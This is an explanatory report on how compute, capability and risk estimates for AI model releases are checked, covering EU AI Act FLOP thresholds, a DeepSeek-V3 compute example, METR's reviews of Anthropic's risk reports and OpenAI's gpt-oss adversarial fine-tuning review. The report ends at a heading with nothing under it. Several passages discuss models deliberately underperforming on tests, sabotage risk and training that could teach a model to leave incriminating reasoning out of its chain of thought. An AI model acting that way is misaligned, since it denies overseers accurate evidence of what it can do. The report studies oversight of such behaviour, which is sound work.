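# Independent Review of Compute and Capability Estimates in AI Model Release Decisions

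## Release estimates and the people who check them

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, publish estimates about a model around the time they release it. These may cover how much computation was used to train the model, what it can do, or how likely it is to contribute to serious harm. Developers and regulators use the estimates to decide which safeguards and legal duties apply to the model. The developer usually produces them itself, because it holds the training records and has the model first. Anyone else who checks them may therefore see only part of the evidence. A second reviewer is a person or body, inside or outside the company, that checks an estimate it did not produce.

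### Three kinds of estimate

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers calculate it from hardware records or from the size of the model and its training data. Under the EU's AI Act, a model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to belong to the class "with systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks and then evaluate the model, assess its risks, report incidents and provide cybersecurity protection, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of how to format the figure in a notification.

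An error in a compute estimate matters more when the estimate is close to the notification threshold of 10²⁵. A provider that reports 2.3 × 10²⁵ would still owe the notification if the true amount were half that. But if a provider reports 9 × 10²⁴ and the figure is slightly more than 10% too low, it would miss a legal duty.

A capability estimate is a claim about what a model can or cannot do, drawn from tests, surveys or expert judgement. Developers compare it with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a company policy or a law calls for further safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and it also requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches Critical. OpenAI reported that the default version of gpt-oss-120b,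 a model that anyone can download, stayed below its indicative thresholds for High in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in AI self-improvement. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model.

Showing that a model cannot do a task is harder than showing that it can, because a test only measures what the testers managed to get out of the model. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and it can include better prompts, extra tools, further training or many attempts at the same task. Anthropic described its model Claude Opus 4 as prone to clear errors on tasks that need more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests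 AI models, thought it plausible that a very expensive set-up, such as one that takes a vote over 1,000 samples, could get reliable work out of the same model on many hour-long software tasks. METR did not think this changed the overall risk much. Testers also read the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, partly to look for signs of deliberate underperformance.

Of the three kinds of estimate, a risk estimate depends least on things that can be counted. In the report that METR reviewed, Anthropic put the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at "very low but not negligible". It based that judgment on test results, existing safeguards and claims about what the models could hide. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's safety policy by Williams and Freund, Anthropic now publishes such arguments every three to six months in Risk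 Reports, which set out the overall risk and the company's reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models. Anthropic also makes fixed commitments for some thresholds. At the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, it commits to keeping at least its current protections, which include access controls and programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. But in February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause, so a finding of high risk would not by itself stop a release.

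Training compute is the easiest of these figures to define, and it has the firmest consequences. Crossing 10²⁵ FLOP triggers a legal duty to notify, even if the provider then argues that its model deserves an exception. OpenAI's High threshold leaves more room for judgement, since the company weighs test scores alongside threat models and available safeguards. When a company makes a risk estimate, it is mostly just obliged to explain its reasoning.

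The three also depend on one another. The Commission uses compute as a proxy for capability, though it acknowledges that the proxy is imperfect. Risk arguments then rely heavily on capability claims. Anthropic's case about Opus 4 drew partly on effective compute, which is the computation that would have been needed to reach the same performance with a fixed, older set of algorithms. An error in a compute estimate can therefore affect a risk verdict even if the verdict contains no numbers.

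### Five kinds of error

An estimate can go wrong in at least five ways. METR's published reviews supply an example of each:

- Arithmetic. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff about its model Claude Opus 4.6 and counted one missing answer as a negative one, as METR (2026) pointed out.
- Wrong input data. An early version of ProtocolQA, a biology test of whether a model can spot errors in laboratory protocols, overestimated performance, according to METR (2025).
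- Unsuitable method. The lowest probability the 16 staff could choose for Opus 4.6 being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months was "<50%", an option too coarse to support a verdict of "very low"; the objection appears in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).
- False assumption. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on its models' chain of thought, then investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible.
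- Omitted scenario. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, but left out the case in which AI carries out all the work while humans choose the direction, which METR thought could still speed up progress massively.

Repeating the calculation behind an estimate catches only arithmetic errors. In one of its worked examples, the Commission estimated the training compute of an unnamed language model by multiplying 370,000 hours of chip time by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 50%. It printed 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Anyone who repeats the multiplication gets 6.59 × 10²³, which shows that the Commission made the harmless mistake of truncating the result instead of rounding it up. If the chips actually ran at 35% of their peak speed, the true total would be about 4.6 × 10²³, or 30% lower, but repeating the multiplication would not reveal the error. Similarly,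 if the developer's records of chip hours omitted part of the training, a second person using the same records would get the same wrong answer.

Every item on the list except arithmetic involves someone assuming that the data were sound, that the method could answer the question, that a stated fact was true, or that nobody had forgotten a scenario. These can all be called "assumption errors" because the conclusion can be wrong even when every sum is correct.

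The two groups are not entirely distinct. The missing survey answer looks like a simple miscount, but someone had to decide how to classify the respondent before counting them. Anthropic's view was that the respondent had "clearly" been answering a different question.

### Four ways to check

Recalculation means repeating a calculation with the same inputs and method. It takes little work if the reviewer has the inputs. Readers of Anthropic's report saw only a summary of the survey, so they could not recount the answers. METR learned about the missing answer because Anthropic described in correspondence its follow-up with individual respondents.

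In a methodology review, the reviewer examines how the developer designed and analysed a test, without running it again. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss-120b, where the question was whether an attacker could retrain the model into something dangerous. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the experiments needed infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major AI labs have. A methodology review is well suited to checking whether a test can show what the developer wants it to show. It can also uncover bad data if the reviewer knows what to check. For example, METR recommended further robustness checks on ProtocolQA, and the follow-up included a corrected version and fresh runs for all the models. The weak point of a methodology review is its scope. OpenAI did not ask METR whether an actor with more resources than OpenAI's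 threat model allowed for could make gpt-oss dangerous, so the review did not cover that scenario.

Re-estimation means producing the figure again, from separate data or by a separate method, and comparing the results. METR does this when it measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled-human time) that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It had measured several Claude models on its own software tasks, and it drew on those results when it reviewed Anthropic's reports. When two estimates disagree, at least one is wrong, though the gap alone doesn't show which one or why. Agreement is harder to interpret, because if both teams made the same weak attempt at elicitation, they will both underestimate the model and their matching figures will wrongly appear to confirm each other.

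The fourth way is to question the argument claim by claim. METR splits a risk report into its main claims and asks of each whether the developer has explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning holds, and whether METR agrees. Judging these separately, rather than giving a single pass or fail, lets METR agree with a conclusion while finding the case for it inadequate. On Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR agreed that the risk was very low but held that the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. In a somewhat similar review of Anthropic's separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) accepted the overall conclusion but considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

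This kind of review often comes with an assurance checklist, a list of premises that the reviewer asks the developer to confirm because the reviewer's conclusion depends on them. The mistaken statement about chain-of-thought pressure was an answer to one of these checklists. The premise mattered because pressure on the reasoning text could teach a model to leave out incriminating reasoning, and a clean chain of thought would then be poor evidence that the model was harmless. Anthropic found the error through its own investigation after METR asked for details, so the method depends on the developer being willing to recheck its answers. A reviewer may also be unable to check figures that come from inside the company. METR received Anthropic's effective-compute estimates and some explanation of how the company had made them, but could not directly verify that they were accurate.

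Roughly, then, the four checks reach the five errors like this:

| Way to check | Arithmetic | Wrong input data | Unsuitable method | False assumption | Omitted scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculation | Yes, with the raw inputs | No | No | No | No |
| Methodology review | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes | If it concerns the test | Only within the agreed scope |
| Re-estimation | Yes, as a gap between figures | If the new data are separate | If the new method differs | If the second team does not share it | Rarely |
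| Questioning claim by claim | By luck | Rarely | Yes | Yes, if the developer answers fully | Yes |

### Who does the checking

The reviewers closest to the estimates work for the developer. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote its own review of the 2025 sabotage report, and Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, examined the gpt-oss retraining experiments before release. The group makes recommendations that OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the decision. Internal reviewers can in principle see the raw data and talk to the people who produced it, but they all work for the same company, which wants to release the model.

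The next group is outsiders who work under an agreement with the developer. Of these, METR has the most detailed public record. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment with four developers at once, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In November 2026 OpenAI went further and signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models among the things they may see, depending on what each assessment needs. This access is much broader than a draft report and a set of written answers. It still appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers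 worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Unlike both groups, regulators can decide as well as advise. If a provider argues that its model passed 10²⁵ FLOP but poses no systemic risk, the European Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative if the provider failed to notify it, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules with fines.

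Finally, anyone can work from public data. The Commission did this for the chip-hours example above, taking the hours from the model's published documentation. Researchers and journalists can do the same if the developer has published the necessary figures. Otherwise, they depend on what it chooses to disclose. For example, a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), drew attention to an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier (a screening program) and to the resulting worse risk rating. Anthropic had initially missed the gap but disclosed it in its risk report.

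### What makes a reviewer independent

A reviewer from outside the company is not necessarily independent. Williams and Freund complain that under Anthropic's current policy, which calls for outside review of Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances, the company "will effectively be grading its own homework". An outside reviewer removes that problem, but whoever pays the reviewer, sets the scope or is able to stop publication can still influence the review. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the review of the February 2026 report, but did not use it, and METR published a critical review. Readers should still want to know that the right existed, because they can't tell a blocked review from one that never took place.

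A reviewer also needs evidence of its own. If METR had relied only on what Anthropic presented in February 2026, it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the model had by then been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. Neither depended on Anthropic's survey, so a flaw in the survey could not affect them. However, the evidence from public use was available only because the model had already been released.

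Reviewers with more independence tend to have less access. The blogger can publish without permission but sees only public information. The Alignment Stress-Testing team is close to the evidence but works for the company whose report it is judging. Contracted reviewers fall between the two, getting access by accepting conditions, most often confidentiality and a check by the developer before they publish.

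## Training compute: checking a figure against a legal threshold

To check a model against the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a provider first has to decide which operations to count and then estimate the total, because the usual methods give only an approximation. The European Commission covered both steps in the annex to its July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them.

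### What goes into the count

The threshold applies to cumulative compute. The European Commission generally wants a provider to include all the computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. That covers pre-training (the first, large run on general data), later fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic data (training material that a model wrote). A provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 has to count the computation for all 100. If it builds a model by combining the parameters (the numbers learned in training) of existing models, it also has to include the computation used to train those models.

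The provider can leave out the computation it spent on:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
- exploratory research and failed experiments, where only the lessons that people learned carry over;
- training a "parent" model whose outputs then teach the new one, a technique called distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during training;
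- recalculating intermediate values to save memory.

Experts disagree about some of these rules, and the choice of rule can change the total a lot. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data that could be reused to train other models, even though the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation as something to count. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one, the study would count only the largest. That gives a total of 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas the Commission's rule on combined parameters points to 10²⁶.

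### When to notify, and how wrong the figure may be

The duty to notify can begin before training does. Providers reserve chips well in advance, so the European Commission expects them to estimate cumulative training compute before they start pre-training. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵, the two-week notification deadline starts. If it doesn't, the provider still has to monitor compute for the rest of the model's life, because the Commission treats any later training by the same provider as part of the same model. A model could be released below the threshold and cross it a year later through further fine-tuning.

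A provider may use any estimation method, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It must also document its assumptions and the uncertainty. If the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, an error within that margin could put the true value on the other side of the legal threshold.

### Two formulas

The first method works from the design of the model:

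operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one. For every token in training, the model makes a forward pass to produce a prediction and a backward pass to calculate how to adjust the parameters. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass takes about four, for a total of about six per parameter. In one example, the European Commission calculates that training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

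The second method works from the hardware:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip could perform in theory. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip achieves in practice. Chips fall short of their peak partly because they wait for data to arrive from memory, and partly because some calculations can't start until others finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual utilisation for training language models at 20% to 60%.

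The two formulas use almost entirely different inputs, so applying both to the same model is a simple form of re-estimation. The European Commission estimated eight models in its annex, using only one method for each. One is the model with 370,000 chip-hours, where repeating the multiplication found only a truncated digit. The Commission describes this model as having 1 billion parameters. For the first formula to give the same total, the developer would have needed to train it on about 110 trillion tokens, three times the largest number in any of the other examples. At 20% utilisation instead of the assumed 50%, the number would still be 44 trillion. The developer may have used that much text, but it seems likelier that the chip-hours included other work, such as running a larger model to teach this one.

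### Where the formulas go wrong

The first formula assumes that every parameter takes part in processing every token, which is true of "dense" models. Many recent models use a sparse design called a mixture of experts, which contains many sub-networks (the experts) and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the active parameters, those that a token passes through. The Commission's version of the formula uses the total number of parameters, but the Commission limits it to "some dense large language models". Someone who overlooked that limit and applied the formula to a sparse model would overestimate its compute, perhaps many times over.

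The simple formula also ignores text length. In a step called attention, the model compares each token with others in the same text, and this work grows as the text gets longer. For Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, Erben and colleagues found that a detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the simple formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵, about 6% less. Only around 5% of that model's training used very long texts, so the gap could be wider for a model trained mainly on them.

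The European Commission tries to exclude such cases in a footnote, but the footnote appears to contain a mistake. It allows the formula when the number of parameters is much larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. For an input of 128,000 tokens, one twelfth is about 11,000, and every large language model has far more parameters than that, so the condition excludes nothing. In the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the Commission cites for the formula, the model's width must be much larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens. Width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. It is usually in the thousands, so that condition can fail.

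When a provider uses synthetic data or reinforcement learning, it can miss the compute used to generate what the model trains on. In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Producing the attempts takes forward passes, which a provider will miss if it counts only the tokens it finally trained on. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to choose each move and only 10¹¹ to learn from it, so counting only the learning would miss over 99% of the compute. For language models the omission has usually been much smaller, but it may be growing. Erben and colleagues also cite an estimate that around 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, went into training after the pre-training stage.

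The hardware method counts all of this work if it ran on the provider's own chips. It misses the compute used to generate synthetic data bought from another company, because those chip-hours are in that company's records. The method can also overcount, because chip logs don't separate the operations that the Commission includes from those it excludes, such as training a reward model on the same machines. The methods also give different results when a run goes wrong and the developer restarts from an earlier point. The chip-hours include the abandoned stretch, but a calculation based on the size of the final dataset leaves it out.

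Utilisation is often the least certain input to the hardware formula. An outsider who has to guess it within the usual range of 20% to 60% can be wrong by a factor of three from this input alone. Peak speed can also cause errors, because chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its numerical precision, so a developer that trains in 8-bit but uses the 16-bit peak speed in the formula could report about half the true total.

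### A worked example: DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, a sparse language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, suits this exercise because the developer published the inputs for both formulas. In its technical report, DeepSeek (2024) states that the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The company also reports 2.788 million chip-hours of training on Nvidia H800s.

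The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 that complies with export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later DeepSeek paper, describes it as similar to the H100 but with slower links between chips and slower double-precision arithmetic, which language models don't normally use in training. The Commission's peak figure for the H100, 989 trillion operations per second, should therefore hold for the H800 at 16-bit precision. DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit precision, where the peak is about twice as high.

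| Basis of the estimate | Calculation | Result in FLOP | Compared with 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | One third of it |
| All parameters | 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | Six times over |
| Chip-hours at full 16-bit speed | 2.788 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | Just under |
| Chip-hours at full 8-bit speed | Twice the line above | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | Twice over |

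Suppose an analyst enters all 671 billion parameters, gets 6.0 × 10²⁵, and concludes that DeepSeek-V3 is far over the threshold. A colleague who repeats the multiplication will get the same figure and approve it. Checking the chip-hours would reveal that the figure is impossible, because even if every chip had run at its full 8-bit speed for every second of training, the hardware could have supplied only a third of that amount. The colleague would then know that a premise must be wrong, and the obvious candidate is the number of parameters.

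The hardware figures are much less useful for showing that DeepSeek-V3 is *below* the threshold. The 8-bit ceiling is twice the 10²⁵ threshold, so the model stays under it only if utilisation was below about 50% of the 8-bit peak. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and used the Commission's assumption of 50% would get 9.9 × 10²⁴, which is almost exactly on the threshold and three times the estimate from active parameters. With 60%, which is still in the usual range, the outsider would wrongly report a crossing. The estimate from active parameters implies that the chips achieved only about 17% of their 8-bit peak, or 33% of their 16-bit peak. DeepSeek mixed the two precisions, so the most suitable peak lies somewhere between them.

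Zhao and colleagues estimate that training takes about 250 billion operations per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, which provides another check on the lower figure. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, around 13% more than the simple formula gives. Attention probably accounts for most of the difference. Their table isn't entirely consistent with the formula, though. It lists 394 billion operations per token for a dense model with 72 billion parameters, but six operations per parameter alone would give 432 billion.

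DeepSeek's table of costs may omit some compute that the Commission would count, but the omission is very unlikely to be large enough to bring the total up to 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek states that the table excludes earlier research and experiments, which the Commission would also exclude. However, the company used a model from its R1 series to teach DeepSeek-V3 to reason, and the table has no separate line for generating that material. Under the Commission's rules, those forward passes count if the data are not public. A forward pass takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. If the R1 model had the same 37 billion active parameters as DeepSeek-V3, it would have had to generate about 90 trillion tokens to bring the total up to 10²⁵, which is six times the whole pre-training dataset.

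None of these checks can confirm the reported chip-hours. DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other, since 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on 2,048 chips comes to 54 days, and the company reports that pre-training took less than two months. But all of these figures come from DeepSeek, and a developer that wanted to understate its compute could report equally consistent ones. METR had a similar difficulty with Anthropic's effective-compute figures.

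### What other people found in DeepSeek's figures

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives an outside estimate of the compute used to train DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model. It applied a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives 13.4 trillion tokens. From this it calculated 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Because the calculation did not start from the reported chip-hours, the match is fairly good evidence that they are plausible for a model of this kind. The cost estimates were much further apart, at $2.9 million in the paper and $5.6 million from DeepSeek, mostly because the two assumed different prices for computation. Any attempt to work back from a training budget to a number of operations will also depend on the price assumed.

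*DeepResearchEval* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems that write research reports, gives an example of a copying error. A program checked a claim that DeepSeek-V3 had taken "2,788M" chip-hours to train, found 2.788M in DeepSeek's paper, and flagged the thousand-fold difference. A human annotator had marked the claim "Right", apparently missing the error, but the final judgment was that the program was correct. Dividing by the number of chips would also have exposed the mistake, since 2,788 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips is about 155 years.

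The review caught an arithmetic error, but it also introduced a false statement about DeepSeek's paper. The program wrongly objected that the training cost of $5.6 million was an outside estimate that did not appear in the paper. The paper gives a total of $5.576 million and explains that this assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The final judgment upheld the program's verdict without commenting on the false objection.

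### Verifying what a provider declares

A provider's notification must give the estimated total compute to two significant figures and describe how the provider arrived at it. Erben and colleagues would also ask for the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the design of the model, the size of the dataset and the training schedule. They would require every provider to report both a hardware estimate and a parameter estimate, whereas the Commission lets providers choose one. Across 23 pairs of estimates from a database kept by the research organisation Epoch AI, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, more than the 30% that the Commission tolerates. A provider close to the threshold could therefore, in good faith, choose the method that puts it under.

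Comparing the two estimates is also the study's main test for a false declaration. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. This seems too lenient, since they also cite a finding that the methods differ by a factor of two at most. A provider whose true total was 4 × 10²⁵ could report 9 × 10²⁴ by one method and an honest figure by the other, and the gap would still be well below a factor of ten. A regulator could reasonably start asking questions at a factor of three.

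The study also gives inconsistent advice on how to settle on a single figure. The main text recommends the geometric mean of the two estimates, and the annex recommends the harmonic mean. The choice hardly matters when the estimates nearly agree, but it does for the mistaken DeepSeek figure of 6.0 × 10²⁵ and a hardware estimate of about 3.5 × 10²⁴ (the chip-hours at 35% of the 16-bit peak). Their geometric mean is 1.4 × 10²⁵, above the threshold, and their harmonic mean is 6.6 × 10²⁴, below it. Neither average is worth using here, because one of the inputs is wrong. The two estimates differ by a factor of 17, enough to trigger even the study's own alarm, and the regulator should find the cause before averaging them.

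A regulator could make a third estimate by inferring chip-hours from the energy that training consumed. Erben and colleagues consider this kind of cross-checking highly feasible because the AI Act already lets the Commission request the necessary documents. They concede that it can't expose a fraudulent provider that makes all its figures agree. The regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware to detect that kind of fraud.

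Cloud companies could supply evidence that the provider does not control. They rent out many of the chips used for large training runs, and they already record how many chips a customer had and for how long, for billing and performance monitoring. These records give an upper limit on the size of a run. A determined provider could still split its training among several cloud companies, and some AI developers are closely tied to the cloud company they use, or part of it. The Commission would also face a legal obstacle because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so it would depend on foreign governments or voluntary cooperation.

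### Finding runs that nobody declared

Cross-checking works only for training runs that a provider has declared. To find undeclared runs, a regulator first has to know who could have carried them out. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks must do to prevent money laundering. A 2023 US executive order included a limited version of this requirement, covering foreign customers who trained highly capable models.

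The regulator could also keep a map of large computing clusters and their owners. Some of this information is public because companies often announce big chip purchases, and chip sellers could report large sales. The study mentions satellite images and energy tracking as a last resort. The map would show who is able to train a model above the threshold, but not who has done so. Employees would know if their company had, and EU law already protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act. The study recommends secure channels through which staff at AI developers and cloud companies could report undeclared runs. Chips that log their own activity would in theory reveal the compute used in both declared and undeclared runs, but the necessary technology doesn't exist yet.

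A regulator would also need enough staff to follow up. The study's forecasts of how many models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, at dates from August 2025 to August 2026, range from 25 to 2,007. Officials could re-estimate the compute for all 25 models, but with 2,007 they would have to check a few and trust the reported figures for the rest. This is one reason the study recommends raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP.

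### Estimating compute that a developer keeps secret

Most developers don't publish their training compute, so outsiders such as Epoch AI estimate it from public information. If a developer has disclosed the number of parameters and tokens, outsiders can use the first formula. Otherwise, they look for the size of the cluster and the length of the training run, and use the second.

The result can be very uncertain. Erben and colleagues repeat a report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips, and the Commission puts the peak speed of an A100 at 300 trillion operations per second. An outsider who knew nothing else could fill the gaps with typical values from the study, which are two to four months of training at 20% to 60% utilisation. The resulting estimates would range from 7.8 × 10²⁴ to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of six, and the threshold lies inside that range. One more fact,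 such as the exact length of the run, would cut the uncertainty in half.

The published error figures for this kind of work are more reassuring, but they need careful interpretation. In a 2022 analysis for Epoch AI, Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and colleagues found that the two methods usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two, even when some inputs are guesses. Sevilla and Heim also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study that relies on this analysis. The 23 pairs of estimates with an average gap of 1.4 come from models whose developers disclosed the necessary details. The errors are probably larger for the most secretive developers, but nobody can measure them without the true figures.

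Outsiders can also estimate a model's training compute roughly from its test scores, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use this relationship to identify models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. But the scores alone can't show whether a developer trained its model efficiently or under-reported its compute. DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as the leading closed models of the time, on roughly a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, so this test might well have flagged it for investigation. Investigators would then have needed the chip logs, which only DeepSeek has.

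## OpenAI's gpt-oss: outside review of a capability test before release

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run or alter the model on their own machines. OpenAI can't take back a downloaded copy or add safeguards to it later. So besides testing the model as released, the company had to find out whether someone could retrain it to reach the "High" capability threshold in biology or cybersecurity.

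OpenAI defines the High capability level qualitatively. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. In cybersecurity, it must remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety policies, quoted both definitions in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* and said the cybersecurity one "sounds pretty vague".

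OpenAI investigated the question by adversarial fine-tuning, in which its own staff played the attacker, retrained the model to be as capable as possible in the two fields, and tested the result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an attacker with strong machine-learning skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to train a similar model from scratch. On OpenAI's own tests, the retrained model mostly scored below o3, an earlier model that the company had judged to be below High. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained gpt-oss was also below High.

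### What the reviewers saw

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) names three outside reviewers: METR, SecureBio (a non-profit that works on biological risk) and Daniel Kang, a researcher who studies how well AI agents exploit software flaws. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the retraining data and test transcripts. They could then question the paper's authors in a one-hour session.

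The draft's results and the transcripts came from a different model, o4-mini. According to METR, OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss in light of the reviewers' recommendations. This meant the reviewers could still change the method, but they had to judge it on a substitute model. o4-mini was a reasonable substitute because Wallace and colleagues found that it scored about the same as gpt-oss on general and biology tests. But METR mentions no transcripts from gpt-oss, and it used the published paper to check OpenAI's follow-up. If a tool had broken during the gpt-oss runs and lowered the scores, the reviewers would probably not have known.

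OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. A suggestion had to concern better elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess the model's capabilities as a whole, or whether OpenAI should release it. The time limit seems the hardest condition to justify. It excluded any flaw that would take two months to fix, however serious, even though OpenAI could have delayed the release and could not reverse it afterward.

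### What they recommended

METR made 17 recommendations: seven on elicitation, six on additional tests, one on safeguards and three requests for information. It labelled six of them high-urgency:

- run further robustness checks on ProtocolQA, the test on errors in laboratory protocols;
- strengthen the retraining for the kind of task that ProtocolQA measures;
- show how scores change when the model gets more computation for each question;
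- state what resources the assumed attacker has;
- separate refusals from failures;
- give clear criteria for High, and justify them.

Most of these concern assumptions. For example, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer them. The retrained version beat the expert baseline, so the zero did not show a lack of ability. Neither METR nor OpenAI reports that the reviewers found an arithmetic error.

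OpenAI doesn't attribute recommendations to individual reviewers, so the written advice of SecureBio and Kang is hard to separate from METR's. Some of OpenAI's changes go beyond METR's urgent list. For example, it replaced an out-of-date virology test with the latest version and explained how it had calculated its expert baselines. At least one reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because the test covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying that ProtocolQA gave a signal that its other tests did not.

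SecureBio also tested the retrained model and found that it generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model that had not been retrained for the comparison, but was less reliable and thorough than o3. Wallace and colleagues report that the retrained model scored about the same as o3 on average across the four automated tests that SecureBio and OpenAI ran together. The gap to o3 was therefore smaller on these tests than on OpenAI's own, which matters because METR described o3 as already close to High.

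Two more open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out after SecureBio finished. OpenAI itself compared them with gpt-oss and used the results to argue that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models can do in biology. Neither OpenAI nor METR mentions an outside check of that comparison.

### The ProtocolQA correction

o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of the four biology tests. ProtocolQA was the only one left, so it could decide whether a model counted as High. An earlier version of the test overestimated performance, as METR reported. OpenAI fixed the problems and reran all the models.

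METR doesn't explain what error was corrected, or whether the reviewers or OpenAI's staff found it. OpenAI mentions only a rerun of o3 with a list of blocked websites, which suggests that a model with web access might have been able to look up some of the answers. Neither organisation gives the scores before and after the correction.

The fault made models look more capable than they were. Correcting it helped the case for release, so OpenAI had a strong incentive to do it. The correction is therefore good evidence that a review can improve a test, but weak evidence that reviewers can get a developer to accept findings that weigh against release.

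OpenAI also added a new test, TroubleshootingBench, based on laboratory protocols that experts had worked with themselves and that aren't available online. This partly re-estimated the models' capability, using questions whose answers they couldn't have looked up. All the models scored below OpenAI's threshold of 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores. The threshold equals about 19 correct answers out of 52, and with so few experts, it depends on how well the third- or fourth-best happened to do.

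### How many recommendations OpenAI adopted

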